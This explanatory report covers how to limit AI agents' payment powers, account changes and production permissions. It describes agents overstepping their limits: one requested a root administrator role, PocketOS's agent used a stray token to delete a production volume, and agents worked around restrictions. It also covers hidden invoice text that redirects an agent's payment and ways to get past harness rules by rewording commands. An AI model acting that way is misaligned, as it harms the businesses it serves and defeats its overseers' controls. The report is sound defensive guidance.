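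Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the notice must come at the start of the first interaction. A bot that signs its emails with a human name would presumably need such a notice. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement.

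The duty falls on the provider, which may be the company itself. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name is a provider. If the hotel group uses a finished product under the vendor's name, the vendor is normally the provider. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they apply only once it has formally adopted them in all EU languages (accompanying communication, European Commission, 2026). The Article 50 duties don't depend on that adoption.

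Drafts that a person sends appear to fall outside the disclosure duty, which covers only direct, two-way exchanges. The law firm Gleiss Lutz reads the guidelines as excluding support staff who use AI help, because a person stands between the system and the customer. One-way notices, such as booking confirmations, also seem to fall outside the duty. The guidelines are stricter for agents that act more freely. According to another law firm, William Fry, if a provider can't reliably tell whether its agent will deal with a person, the agent should disclose that it is AI wherever such contact is reasonably foreseeable.

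A separate rule requires a company to label AI-written text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, including consumer safety, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The rule may not cover an ordinary outage notice, but it might cover a public warning about a safety fault. The Commission defines review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and a spelling check doesn't count. An employee who sends an agent's draft without reading it wouldn't meet that standard either.

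## Why are payments and account changes held for a person?

A hotel group can still dispute a refund that an agent wrongly promised a guest, but once the agent sends it, the money is gone. Companies have a person approve payments partly because some are hard to reverse, and partly because payment law depends on someone having consented. Account changes, such as granting roles or replacing keys, don't move money themselves, but they can change what every later action can do.

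### Identity, permission and intent

When the hotel manager pays a supplier on her bank's website, her login identifies her, and the bank's records show that she may make payments from the hotel's account. She sees the supplier's name and the amount before she confirms, so there is good reason to think she meant to make this particular payment. According to the documentation for AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, today's payment systems assume that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website.

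When the payment provider receives a refund request, the API key shows that the sender holds the hotel's credential and that the credential allows refunds. The provider can't tell from the key whether anyone wanted this guest to get €480 today.

*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, gives a hypothetical case in which a very small business lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays into that account. It was the right agent, and it had permission to pay invoices of that size, but the owner never meant to pay a stranger. "Settle the routine invoices" could mean permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details, or the much broader permission to choose who gets paid.

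AI tools have already pointed shoppers towards fraudsters. The shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and its website closed after the retailer Next bought the brand. Fraudsters set up copies of the site. According to RUSI, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported in June that ChatGPT was including some of these copies in its answers to shopping questions. ChatGPT only recommended the sites, so shoppers still had to decide whether to pay. An agent with a saved card could have completed the purchase before anyone looked at the web address.

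### Charges, refunds and bank transfers

If the booking site charges a guest twice, the hotel can refund the second payment. If the hotel refuses, the guest can usually dispute the charge with the bank that issued the card. A wrong charge is therefore fairly easy to reverse, though the guest may be short of money in the meantime.

Payment rules affect how easily payers can get their money back. EU law gives payers an unconditional right to a refund of a direct debit. Vixio reported that trade associations objected in August 2025 to extending this right to all merchant-initiated payments, which would have let payers request a refund within eight weeks.

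The hotel has no comparable right to take back a refund. If it charges the card again without the guest's agreement, the guest can dispute that charge. Payment providers generally won't refund more than the original charge or send the money to a stranger's card, so a faulty refund script mostly overpays real customers, whom the hotel knows how to reach.

A bank transfer can go to almost any account, including one a fraudster opened last week. The sender's bank can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but the recipient may already have moved it. An agent that can add a new payee and pay it in the same session is therefore more dangerous than one that can only refund cards, even if both have the same spending limit.

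### Laws that assume a person consents

European law requires strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* explains that the payer must prove her identity with at least two of three independent elements: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. The process must also make her aware of the amount and the payee, which is meant to establish that she intends to make this payment.

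An agent has no fingerprint, and giving it both the manager's password and her phone would defeat the purpose of strong authentication. The manager might instead authenticate once when she sets up the agent, which then pays with a token based on that authentication. She might also put a supplier on a list of trusted payees, which exempts later payments from further checks. Solicitors Journal cautions that such an arrangement has to satisfy the rules in substance as well as form. The law firm Ashurst reads the current rules as requiring strong authentication both when an agent initiates a payment for someone and when it sets up a mandate for merchants to take later payments.

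Under the EU's planned Payment Services Regulation, an agent's purchase probably also won't qualify as a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT), such as a monthly subscription charge, which the customer doesn't have to authenticate every time. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) argues that a customer who tells her agent to buy something has triggered the payment herself. The customer must also have given the mandate to the merchant, but she usually gives it to the agent. A standing mandate to the merchant itself would still work.

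Berryman is a payments practitioner giving his own interpretation of a text that was not yet law. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) lists the European Parliament's final vote provisionally for 14 December 2026, and most of the package would not apply until late 2028 or 2029.

United States law relies less on a fixed authentication procedure and more on whether the customer gave someone authority. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits consumers' losses from unauthorized transfers. According to the law firm Goodwin's client alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the rules presume a transfer was authorized if the consumer gave an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what she intended.

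Credit cards give consumers more protection. A consumer can dispute charges for goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the company even if nobody there authorized it. According to Goodwin, this rule covers commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. An agent that has whatever the procedure requires could therefore commit the company to a payment.

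Goodwin calls the legal position between users and their banks largely settled, but the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for banks, describes the 1978 act's application to agents as uncertain. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes that banks can be liable for "incorrect" transfers as well as unauthorized ones. Chargeflow (2026), a payments vendor, found no guidance on AI agents from the US consumer finance regulator as of November 2026. Until a court or the regulator settles the question, a consumer who gives an agent her bank login should probably assume that she will have to pay for its mistakes.

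British law has a similar gap. A payer can consent to payments in advance without approving each one, so the bank in RUSI's invoice example could argue that the owner had authorized the transfer. A separate scheme reimburses consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into sending money, but its definition refers to deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The UK government's July 2026 consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating.

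In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, published guidance telling firms to work out what an agent is allowed to do and what consents are in place. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA also asks firms to consider whether they should accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities would follow. Much of the decision is left to each firm, and the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if somebody else supplies the AI system.

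Little of this protects the hotel group from its own coding agent. Regulation E covers accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Issues Compliance Aid on Electronic Fund Transfers* (2025) notes, so a company's account falls outside it. A refund sent with an API key usually goes through without a person authenticating it. If the hotel group wants somebody to see the amount and the recipient before money leaves, it has to build that step itself.

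### How a signed payment mandate works

AP2 tries to give merchants and payment companies evidence of what the user approved. The evidence takes the form of mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. Suppose the hotel manager asks a shopping agent to buy 200 bath towels by Friday, for at most €1,500, from either of two suppliers. If she doesn't want to approve the final order herself, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* works roughly like this:

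1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what it may buy and the Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Both contain the agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the manager these limits, and she approves them. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
3. The agent chooses towels, and the supplier returns a signed checkout listing the order.
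4. The agent creates closed mandates for that exact checkout and signs them with its own key. The mandates include a hash, a short code computed from the checkout that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
5. The company that holds the manager's payment details checks the Payment Mandate against her limits. If it passes, the company releases a credential for this purchase. A card network may check it too.
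6. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandate, and its payment processor checks that the credential is for this checkout. Both return signed receipts.

If the manager is present, she sees the finished order and approves it directly.

The checks show that the order fits the limits the manager approved, but not that the agent understood her. How an agent works out the user's task is outside AP2's scope. If she wanted dark towels for the pool and the agent's draft said only "bath towels", she might well approve it without noticing, and 200 white towels would pass every check. Her signature also can't show how carefully she read the screen.

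AP2 has other gaps. To stop an agent from buying twice on one approval, AP2 forbids it to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected. The agent itself has to follow this rule, but AP2 elsewhere treats the agent as a potential attacker, so whoever checks the mandates should also record which ones have been used. One company may play every role, so the agent's maker could also run the screen that collects the approval. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party saw, but AP2 doesn't determine who has to pay.

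AP2 is designed for purchases, so it wouldn't stop a coding agent from issuing refunds with the hotel's own key. The hotel can still borrow AP2's approach, in which a person approves limits once and ordinary code enforces them.

### What caps would save in a refund bug

AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists limits that a user can set, including an amount range, a total budget for repeated payments and a set of allowed payees. A company can set similar limits for its own software, starting with a restricted key if its payment provider offers one. For example, a developer's laptop might have a key that can look up charges but can't refund them.

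If a provider's keys can't limit payment amounts, the company can put a server in front of the payment service to enforce the limits, as it can for email. That server holds the real key, so the agent never sees it.

Suppose the developer asks her agent to speed up the job that refunds cancelled bookings. The new version treats every past stay as a cancellation. It goes live at 6 p.m. on Friday and sends a refund every 30 seconds until the manager checks the payment account at 8 a.m. on Saturday. By then the hotel has paid out 1,680 refunds averaging €240 each, or €403,200 in total. At 40 bookings a day, that is about six weeks of sales.

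The loss can't exceed the largest possible payment, times the number of payments per hour, times the hours until somebody stops them. If the most expensive booking costs €2,000, the limits work out as follows:

| Limits on refunds | Calculation | Most the hotel can lose by 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| None | €2,000 × 120 × 14 | €3,360,000 |
| €150 per refund | €150 × 120 × 14 | €252,000 |
| €150 per refund, 10 refunds an hour | €150 × 10 × 14 | €21,000 |
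| The same, and €1,000 in any 24 hours | The daily total applies first | €1,000 |

The figure in the first row is far above the likely loss because few bookings cost €2,000. The cap per refund helps less than it seems to, since the script can still send 120 refunds an hour.

Caps can also help people notice a problem sooner. With a cap of ten refunds per hour, the server would refuse a request within about five minutes. If that refusal alerts someone who can stop the job, the hotel loses at most €1,500, even without a daily limit.

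The limits will sometimes block refunds that the hotel owes. If a burst pipe closes one hotel and sixty guests need their money back, somebody has to raise the limit for the day. The limits also miss small, repeated errors. A bug that adds €20 to each of four daily refunds costs about €2,400 in a month without reaching any limit.

### The case for small payments without approval

Checking every payment can cost more than the mistakes it prevents. If the manager needs two minutes to check a refund and her time costs €30 an hour, each check costs €1. If one refund in a hundred is wrong and the hotel loses the full amount, a check on a €50 refund saves 50 cents on average, even if she catches every error. With these invented numbers, checking is worthwhile only for refunds above €100.

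The calculation treats mistakes as unrelated, but the Friday bug caused the same mistake 1,680 times. A limit on each payment should therefore be combined with a limit on the total. Restricting who can receive the money also helps, because a fraudster who learns that refunds below €100 are automatic can submit many claims for €95. The hotel could allow automatic refunds only to the original card, and only for bookings that the front desk has marked as cancelled.

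People already let some payments go out without approving each one. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) compares agents to direct debits, which a customer sets up once and rarely supervises. GoCardless sells payment services for agents, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the comparison is fair for regular bills. It is weaker when the agent can choose the payee, because a direct debit names the company that collects the money. Lawyers Zammit and Savona note that the EU's compromise text clarifies exemptions from strong authentication for low-value payments and trusted payees, so legislators also accept that some payments don't justify the full check.

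A speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that relying on a person for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic." The Euro Banking Association (2026), an industry body, recommends having people check critical decisions and setting explicit limits on what agents can decide by themselves.

The public is more cautious. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. People also worried much more about an unauthorized payment they couldn't undo than about a bad café recommendation. In a YouGov survey of 2,184 UK adults for GoCardless (2026), 44% wanted the agent's provider to correct a payment mistake, while 22% held the payer accountable. Both surveys asked about shopping. A company that refunds its own customers has more control than a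 shopper, since it can set the limits and absorb a small loss.

### Account changes that affect every later action

All of these limits fail if the agent can change them. In the refund example, an agent with full control of the payment account could create a second key with no caps, which would raise the hotel's maximum loss back to €3,360,000. Account changes therefore need a person's attention even when they cost nothing and look routine.

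Granting a role is the clearest example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal task in which somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing. Claude tried to grant a cloud role with full administrative control at the root of the account, the level that covers everything in it. Anthropic's automated approver blocked the grant because it went far beyond the request. Anthropic is promoting that approver, and its short description doesn't explain why Claude chose the role.

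Suppose the hotel's agent had also given an accountant too broad a role, and nothing had stopped it. The accountant would have opened the bills and noticed nothing wrong. A role that is too broad can go unnoticed for years, whereas deleting a database causes complaints within minutes. Meanwhile, anyone who stole the accountant's password could have deleted the backups, switched off the logs or created more logins. Removing the role later wouldn't remove those logins, so somebody would have to find everything created with it.

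Rotating a key means replacing it with a new one, which is good practice after a leak. If the agent cancels the old key before the website has the new one, guests can't pay, but if it never cancels the old key, whoever stole it can still use it. The agent may also give the new key wider permissions than the old one, perhaps because that is the quickest way to clear an error.

A domain's settings determine where its web traffic and email go. An agent that changes the wrong record can take the hotel's website or email offline, and the problem can last for hours after the record is corrected because other servers keep copies of the incorrect setting. Many services also send password resets by email, so anyone who can redirect the hotel's email may be able to take over its other accounts, including its payment account.

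Changing the bank account that receives the hotel's card takings has a similar effect. One edit redirects every later payout, and a cap on refunds wouldn't stop it. The person approving the change should call the hotel on a phone number already on file to check the new details, not on one from the message requesting it.

Closing an account reduces what the agent can do, but it may be the hardest of these changes to reverse. If an agent closes a cloud account because it looks unused, the databases and backups inside may be deleted too, unless the provider keeps them for a time. If it closes the payment account, the hotel may have to apply for a new one and can't take card payments through the website until it has one.

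## How are an agent's permissions set for production?

A limit on a coding agent works only while the agent can't change it. Setting permissions for production therefore means deciding what the agent may do and enforcing that decision somewhere outside the agent's control.

### From identity to audit log

If the hotel group wants its agent to investigate double bookings in the live system, someone first has to decide whose identity the agent will use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes two options. A user can delegate her own authority to the agent, or the organisation can issue authority to the agent's own identity. If a developer delegates hers, the agent starts with every permission she has collected over the years, and the team has to take some away. A separate account, say `booking-agent`, starts with no permissions. The team can also switch it off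 without locking the developer out, and can tell its log entries apart from hers.

Delegation has advantages too. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web gateway to shared scientific computers where agents act under the scientist's own identity. For each session, the gateway issues a new token for the scheduler that runs the jobs. The facility can trace every job to a person, and no agent can exceed that person's rights. This suits systems where each user has modest rights. The hotel's developer can delete the production database, so an agent acting under her identity could delete it too. If the hotel chooses a separate identity, it also has to record who gave the agent each task, or investigators could trace an action only to `booking-agent` and not to a person.

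Next, the team separates test from production, ideally in different cloud accounts. Production then rejects a test credential, whatever identifier the request contains. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls for separating backups more strictly and for separating any service that can issue credentials. An agent that can request any key from such a service effectively has all of them.

The team then chooses the allowed actions and resources. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels. An agent working on the double bookings might see a database tool but no email tool, and be allowed to use the database tool only in steps that need it. Its queries might cover only the bookings table and return rooms and dates without guests' names. If it starts a helper agent to read test logs, the helper shouldn't get database access.

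Read-only access is a good default for an investigation, but it limits only what the agent can change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that anything an agent can read may leak through its output. The hotel should therefore remove the names before the agent sees the rows.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that there may be no single smallest set of permissions. The hotel's agent could diagnose the double bookings from the server logs, which contain guests' email addresses, or from the bookings table, which doesn't contain them but requires a connection to the live database. Neither set of permissions includes the other, so whoever chooses between them should see both. A simple risk level can hide differences between permissions. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to a permission that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses that accept requests)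 and one that reaches 355.

Access should also expire, perhaps after two hours for this investigation. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes how a permission the agent needed for one step often remains available during later steps, which a time limit alone does not prevent. The paper presents PORTICO, a program that withdraws a permission when the step that justified it ends. A file's name may remain in the agent's context, but the agent needs a new grant to open the file. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service.

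Giving credentials a short expiry mainly protects against theft and later reuse. It does little to prevent mistakes the agent makes while a credential is valid. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a one-minute token would still have allowed it.

The team also has to decide which actions need approval, based on how far each one reaches and whether anyone can undo it. Zapier, which connects business software, has an experimental scheme that builds a credential's policy gradually, starting from an empty one. When the agent's code tries something that no rule covers, Zapier pauses the code and asks the owner, whose answer becomes an allow or deny rule. Permission to read doesn't cover a later attempt to write. If the code is running unattended, it receives an error containing a link for a person to open. The team doesn't have to predict everything the agent will need, but each hurried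 approval can broaden the policy.

Finally, the team records what the agent did. Each entry should include the identity the agent used, the person who set the task, the exact request, the rule or person that allowed it, and the result. The log should be stored where `booking-agent` can't edit it. Logging can't stop a deletion, but it can make another one less likely by showing which permissions the agent doesn't use. If the agent hasn't used a permission for a month, the team has a good reason to remove it.

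### Which rule wins?

Some of these decisions can go into the harness as rules. Claude Code reads allow, ask and deny rules from a settings file, which might look like this for the booking project:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": [
      "Bash(npm test *)",
      "Bash(git commit *)",
      "Bash(aws logs tail *)"
    ],
    "ask": [
      "Bash(git push *)"
    ],
    "deny": [
      "Read(./.env)",
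      "Bash(aws *)"
    ]
  }
}
```

`Bash` is the tool that runs shell commands, and `*` stands for any text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific.

| The agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | It runs | The allow rule covers it |
| `npm test && git push` | Claude Code asks | One half matches the ask rule |
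| `aws logs tail bookings` | Claude Code blocks it | The deny rule for all `aws` commands comes first |
| `git -C . push` | It depends on the session's mode | This is a push, but the text doesn't match the ask rule |
| A Python script that opens `.env` | It depends on the session's mode | The deny rule covers Claude's file tools and recognised commands such as `cat` |

The third row shows an easy mistake. The developer meant to block AWS except for reading logs, but an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule. It would be better to remove the broad deny rule and give the agent an AWS role that can only read logs. AWS would then refuse everything else, however the agent writes the command.

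The last two rows show why Anthropic says such a rule isn't a security boundary around a program. The rule matches the text of a command, and a command written differently can usually run the same program.

In Claude Code, deny rules apply even in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. On personal setups, however, an extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule would block. A company administrator can use a managed settings file to turn off bypass mode and make Claude Code ignore users' and projects' own rules.

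Other products resolve conflicts between rules differently, so a team can't copy its rules from one product to another without checking them. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the data company's coding agent, CoCo, uses a list of patterns to decide whether to ask before editing a file, and the last matching pattern applies. If the list first allows edits to all files and then requires approval for `.env`, CoCo asks before editing `.env`, but it doesn't ask if the two lines are reversed.

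### Five places to enforce a limit

The same restriction can be a sentence in a prompt, a rule in the harness, or a limit built into the credential. These differ in what they stop and in who can change them:

| Place | What it stops | What gets past it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, or an instruction file | Nothing by force; it influences what the model tries | Anything the model does anyway | Anyone whose text the agent reads |
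| The harness | Tool calls that match a rule | The same action in another form | The user, unless an administrator locks the settings |
| The operating-system sandbox | File changes and connections outside a set list, by any program the agent starts | Harmful requests to a permitted site | Whoever controls the sandbox's settings |
| A gateway that holds the credential | Requests outside the gateway's list | Permitted requests with bad contents, and any other copy of the key | Whoever runs the gateway |
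| The provider's own interface | Requests beyond the credential's scope, from any machine | Anything within that scope | The account's administrators, within the options the provider offers |

A sandbox and a narrow credential solve different problems. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, a post from Permit.io, which sells authorization software, points out that an isolated agent with a broad GitHub token and a logged-in cloud tool still has a lot of authority. A sandbox that lets the agent contact GitHub doesn't normally distinguish a request to read a file from one to delete a project.

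Limits enforced by the provider cover the most routes, because every request has to arrive there. In Snowflake, the database's roles apply to every query, regardless of the agent's approval mode. Zapier also checks its rules on its own servers, but only for one type of credential, so code that signs in another way bypasses them.

### PocketOS against each limit

Instructions in the prompt would probably have been the weakest protection for PocketOS. An instruction not to change production might not have helped, because the agent claimed it had assumed its request would affect only staging. One not to delete any volume without asking would have been more likely to help, but it would still have depended on the model following it.

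A harness rule could have blocked the tool that sent the request, but the agent could have sent the same request with a short script. Another rule could have stopped the agent from reading the file where it found the token, if anyone had realised the token was there. An ask rule would have shown someone the request, but to refuse it, that person would have had to recognise the volume identifier in it as the production volume's.

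A sandbox that blocked connections to Railway would have stopped the deletion. But the agent was working on a staging environment, and if that work required Railway's API, the sandbox would have had to allow those connections. A filter that checks only the site's address can't distinguish a staging request from a production one.

A gateway would have held the Railway token and could have refused every `volumeDelete` request. But if the old token had stayed in its file, the agent could have used it to bypass the gateway and contact Railway directly. The sandbox would therefore also have had to block every route to Railway except the one through the gateway.

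If the provider had limited the token to staging, the production deletion would have failed wherever the agent found the token. Railway has since added a deletion delay to its API, which would have let PocketOS recover the volume on its own. Neither measure depends on the model, the command or the developer's laptop, but customers can only choose from the controls the provider offers.

### What products allow by default

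Few users set all five limits themselves, so a product's defaults matter. These defaults change quickly. Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an automated approver, the default on its individual and Team plans in August 2026, and on every plan by November.

| Product, and date of the description | Starting point | What it asks about or blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive session (24 November 2026) | A second model reviews actions | It blocks what the second model judges risky; ask rules still prompt |
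| Claude Code, unattended run (24 November 2026) | Manual mode | It denies calls that need approval unless the user has arranged it beforehand |
| OpenAI Codex (undated) | Commands run without network access and write only in the project folder | It blocks network access and writes elsewhere |
| Salesforce Agentforce Vibes (26 July 2026) | The recommended mode runs read-only actions and listed commands | It asks before file edits, other commands and tools that write |
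| Snowflake CoCo (3 December 2026) | Most file edits run | It asks before terminal commands, database queries, and edits to files such as `.env` |

According to Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety*, a user can turn off approval for tools that write to Salesforce, but deploying and deleting still need approval unless she changes the setting for that particular tool, so a single mistaken click doesn't remove the most important checks. This description is the oldest of the dated ones and the most likely to have changed.

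Snowflake's approval mode has the opposite problem, because it applies to the whole machine. If the developer turns on Bypass Approvals for a throwaway experiment, it will still be on when she next opens the hotel's production project. Even then, a few tools, such as the one that reads the clipboard, always require approval. Snowflake also has a mode much like Claude Code's auto mode, but it is an optional preview, and the company warns that it "isn't a security boundary".

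None of these defaults is a complete production policy. Unlike Codex's network block, Claude Code's reviewer can take the user's request into account, but it can also be wrong. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, although the default mode doesn't require it.

### Why permissions grow too broad

When an agent lacks a permission it needs, the developer sees an error within seconds. She sees no error when it has a permission it doesn't need, so she has a reason to add permissions every day but rarely to remove any.

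Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5% of active users of its command-line tool had written their own allow rule for shell commands, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reported that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which run whatever program they receive. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost every user who wrote rules had at least one that allowed nearly anything, and in the second, about half did.

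A rule that allows an interpreter permits more than it appears to. Suppose the developer gets tired of approving a Python script that formats the occupancy report, so she allows `python *`. The agent can now write a different script that connects to the live database and run it without her approval. A rule for `python occupancy_report.py` would have saved her the same prompts, though even that rule isn't completely safe if the agent can edit the script.

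A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. This is alarming if those sessions had access to production, but the figure doesn't separate sessions on ordinary laptops from those in isolated containers, where Anthropic's documentation recommends the mode. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. That figure combines a serious risk with a choice that may be harmless, such as letting the agent run a test command without asking. Anthropic published these numbers to support making auto mode the default. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules.

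People gave software too many permissions before coding agents arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privilege than they needed. Agents make the problem worse because they may choose a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. According to the same paper, they do this often, partly because they don't try to limit privilege when they plan their steps.

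The simplest way to remove permissions that are no longer needed is to have every permission expire unless someone renews it, so nobody has to remember to delete the old ones. Snowflake instead saves each "Always allow" choice between sessions, but it has a command that clears them all.

### Can an agent choose its own permissions?

Having the agent read its task and request only the permissions it needs would save work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), a project from a technical safety course, argues that this is now feasible. Companies gave people permissions by role because nobody could redo an employee's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions when it assigns the task, and the agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is.

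Models aren't yet good at working out by themselves which permissions an agent needs. In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) built AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model read the instruction and examined the environment, then listed which files the agent should be able to read, write or run. People had reviewed the correct permissions. Programs then checked whether the model's list allowed the task to succeed and whether it allowed an attack to succeed.

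Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed while granting others, in the same list, that were unnecessary or exposed sensitive files. In the hotel's case, a model might omit permission to write to a temporary folder, which the tests need, yet include permission to read `.env`. Telling such a model to be stricter could stop it from granting excess permissions but also make it leave out more of the ones the task needs.

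Letting the models reason for longer didn't solve this. Each model made its own kind of error more consistently. Some produced lists that were too broad, and others produced lists so tight that tasks failed. Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the work into two steps. The model first went through the task and listed everything it might need, then checked each entry for relevance and sensitivity. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to be too strict, and it reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

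AuthBench covers permissions for files. Choosing a cloud role or a payment key may be harder, because the model has to know what each of the provider's named permissions allows. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes related evidence from FORTIS, a benchmark that tests whether models pick the least powerful skill sufficient for a task. Ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial over-privilege across three subject areas.

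A team can still let a model draft the list of permissions if ordinary code enforces a fixed ceiling. For an investigation, the hotel's ceiling might allow reading from production but not writing to it. The code removes any permission above the ceiling. If the draft leaves out a permission the task needs, the task fails and somebody has to add it, which takes time but leaves the hotel's bookings intact.

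### How agents behave when a limit blocks them

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, gives organisations an official basis for such limits on an agent's permissions. Its least-privilege control applies to users and to processes acting for them, so it covers coding agents. Other controls cover network boundaries, file access and process isolation. The current revision, from 2020, predates coding agents, so organisations still have to translate the controls into particular tokens and commands. In an August 2026 post on agents, NIST addresses identity more directly and objects to running agents under local user accounts.

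Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, used these controls to design restrictions and measured how much the restrictions hindered the agents. They ran twelve combinations of model and harness on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three conditions. The agent had full administrator rights in the first condition, ran as an ordinary user in the second, and in the third was also limited to a list of permitted websites and could write only to a few folders. The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them, so an agent that hit a limit saw only an ordinary error.

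Success fell for every combination under the strictest condition, with drops ranging from 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5 to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5. Average cost per task rose, with increases ranging from 16.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 167.3% for Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success and the largest rise in cost, which suggests that it limited the drop by continuing to try, at greater cost.

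Part of the loss was unavoidable because the restrictions made seven tasks impossible. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Agents stopped early in only 2.4% of runs without restrictions and 2.7% with them. More of them ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer.

The agents often kept trying after an error. Runs that met the network block averaged 10.5 refused connections. Davidovich and colleagues read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and attributed almost all of the extra cost to workarounds. For example, the agents built tools from source code when they couldn't download them, or found substitute data.

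In these tests, workarounds mostly wasted money. In a company's systems, the same persistence could lead an agent to look for another credential, as it did at PocketOS. Davidovich and colleagues didn't measure whether their agents looked for other credentials. They tested the cost of the restrictions, not how well the restrictions worked as security. Still, their results are a good reason to remove stray keys before tightening an agent's access. Telling the agent what it can't do and whom to ask may also help, although this study didn't test that.

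Most of the losses were on tasks where the benchmark's known solution needed changes to work under the restrictions. Success on those 32 tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with a drop from 73.8% to 71.8% on the 50 tasks where the solution still worked. A team can do a similar check by running the hotel's normal build and test commands inside the sandbox. If they fail, the agent will probably struggle there too, and the team can fix the rules before it starts.

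### What narrow permissions cost

Suppose the hotel's developer gives her agent 30 tasks a day, and restrictions lower its success rate by 7.4 percentage points, the average in that study. About 2.2 more tasks would fail each day. If each takes her 20 minutes to sort out, she loses roughly 45 minutes a day. That is a lot for a small company, and somebody also has to spend time updating the rules whenever a tool or website changes.

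Permissions that are too narrow can also lead to worse decisions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a company's report that, during a year of internal use, agents with too little visibility reasoned from incomplete information, while broad permissions let small mistakes have large consequences. If the hotel's agent can see bookings but not cancellations, it may report double bookings that don't exist.

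The benefit of restricting an agent's permissions is hard to quantify without a rate of serious accidents. It's easier to estimate the most the team could lose, because that doesn't require predicting which mistake the agent will make. If the agent's credential can only read the bookings table, a mistake may expose guests' data, but it can't delete a reservation or send a refund.

The hotel can avoid much of the burden by applying the strict rules only where they are needed. In a test account with invented guests and no route to production, the agent can have almost every permission, since the team can rebuild the account in an afternoon. Most of the developer's 30 daily tasks belong there. For the few that need live information, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests a read-only monitoring view, which gives the agent more information to reason from.

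The team should also count the harmless actions that its rules block. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring these false denials, the delay and the burden on users alongside the attacks prevented. If the rules stop the agent from reading a harmless log ten times a day, somebody will eventually give it broader access to stop the errors, which is less safe than allowing it to read that one log.

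## Does asking a person to approve catch the dangerous action?

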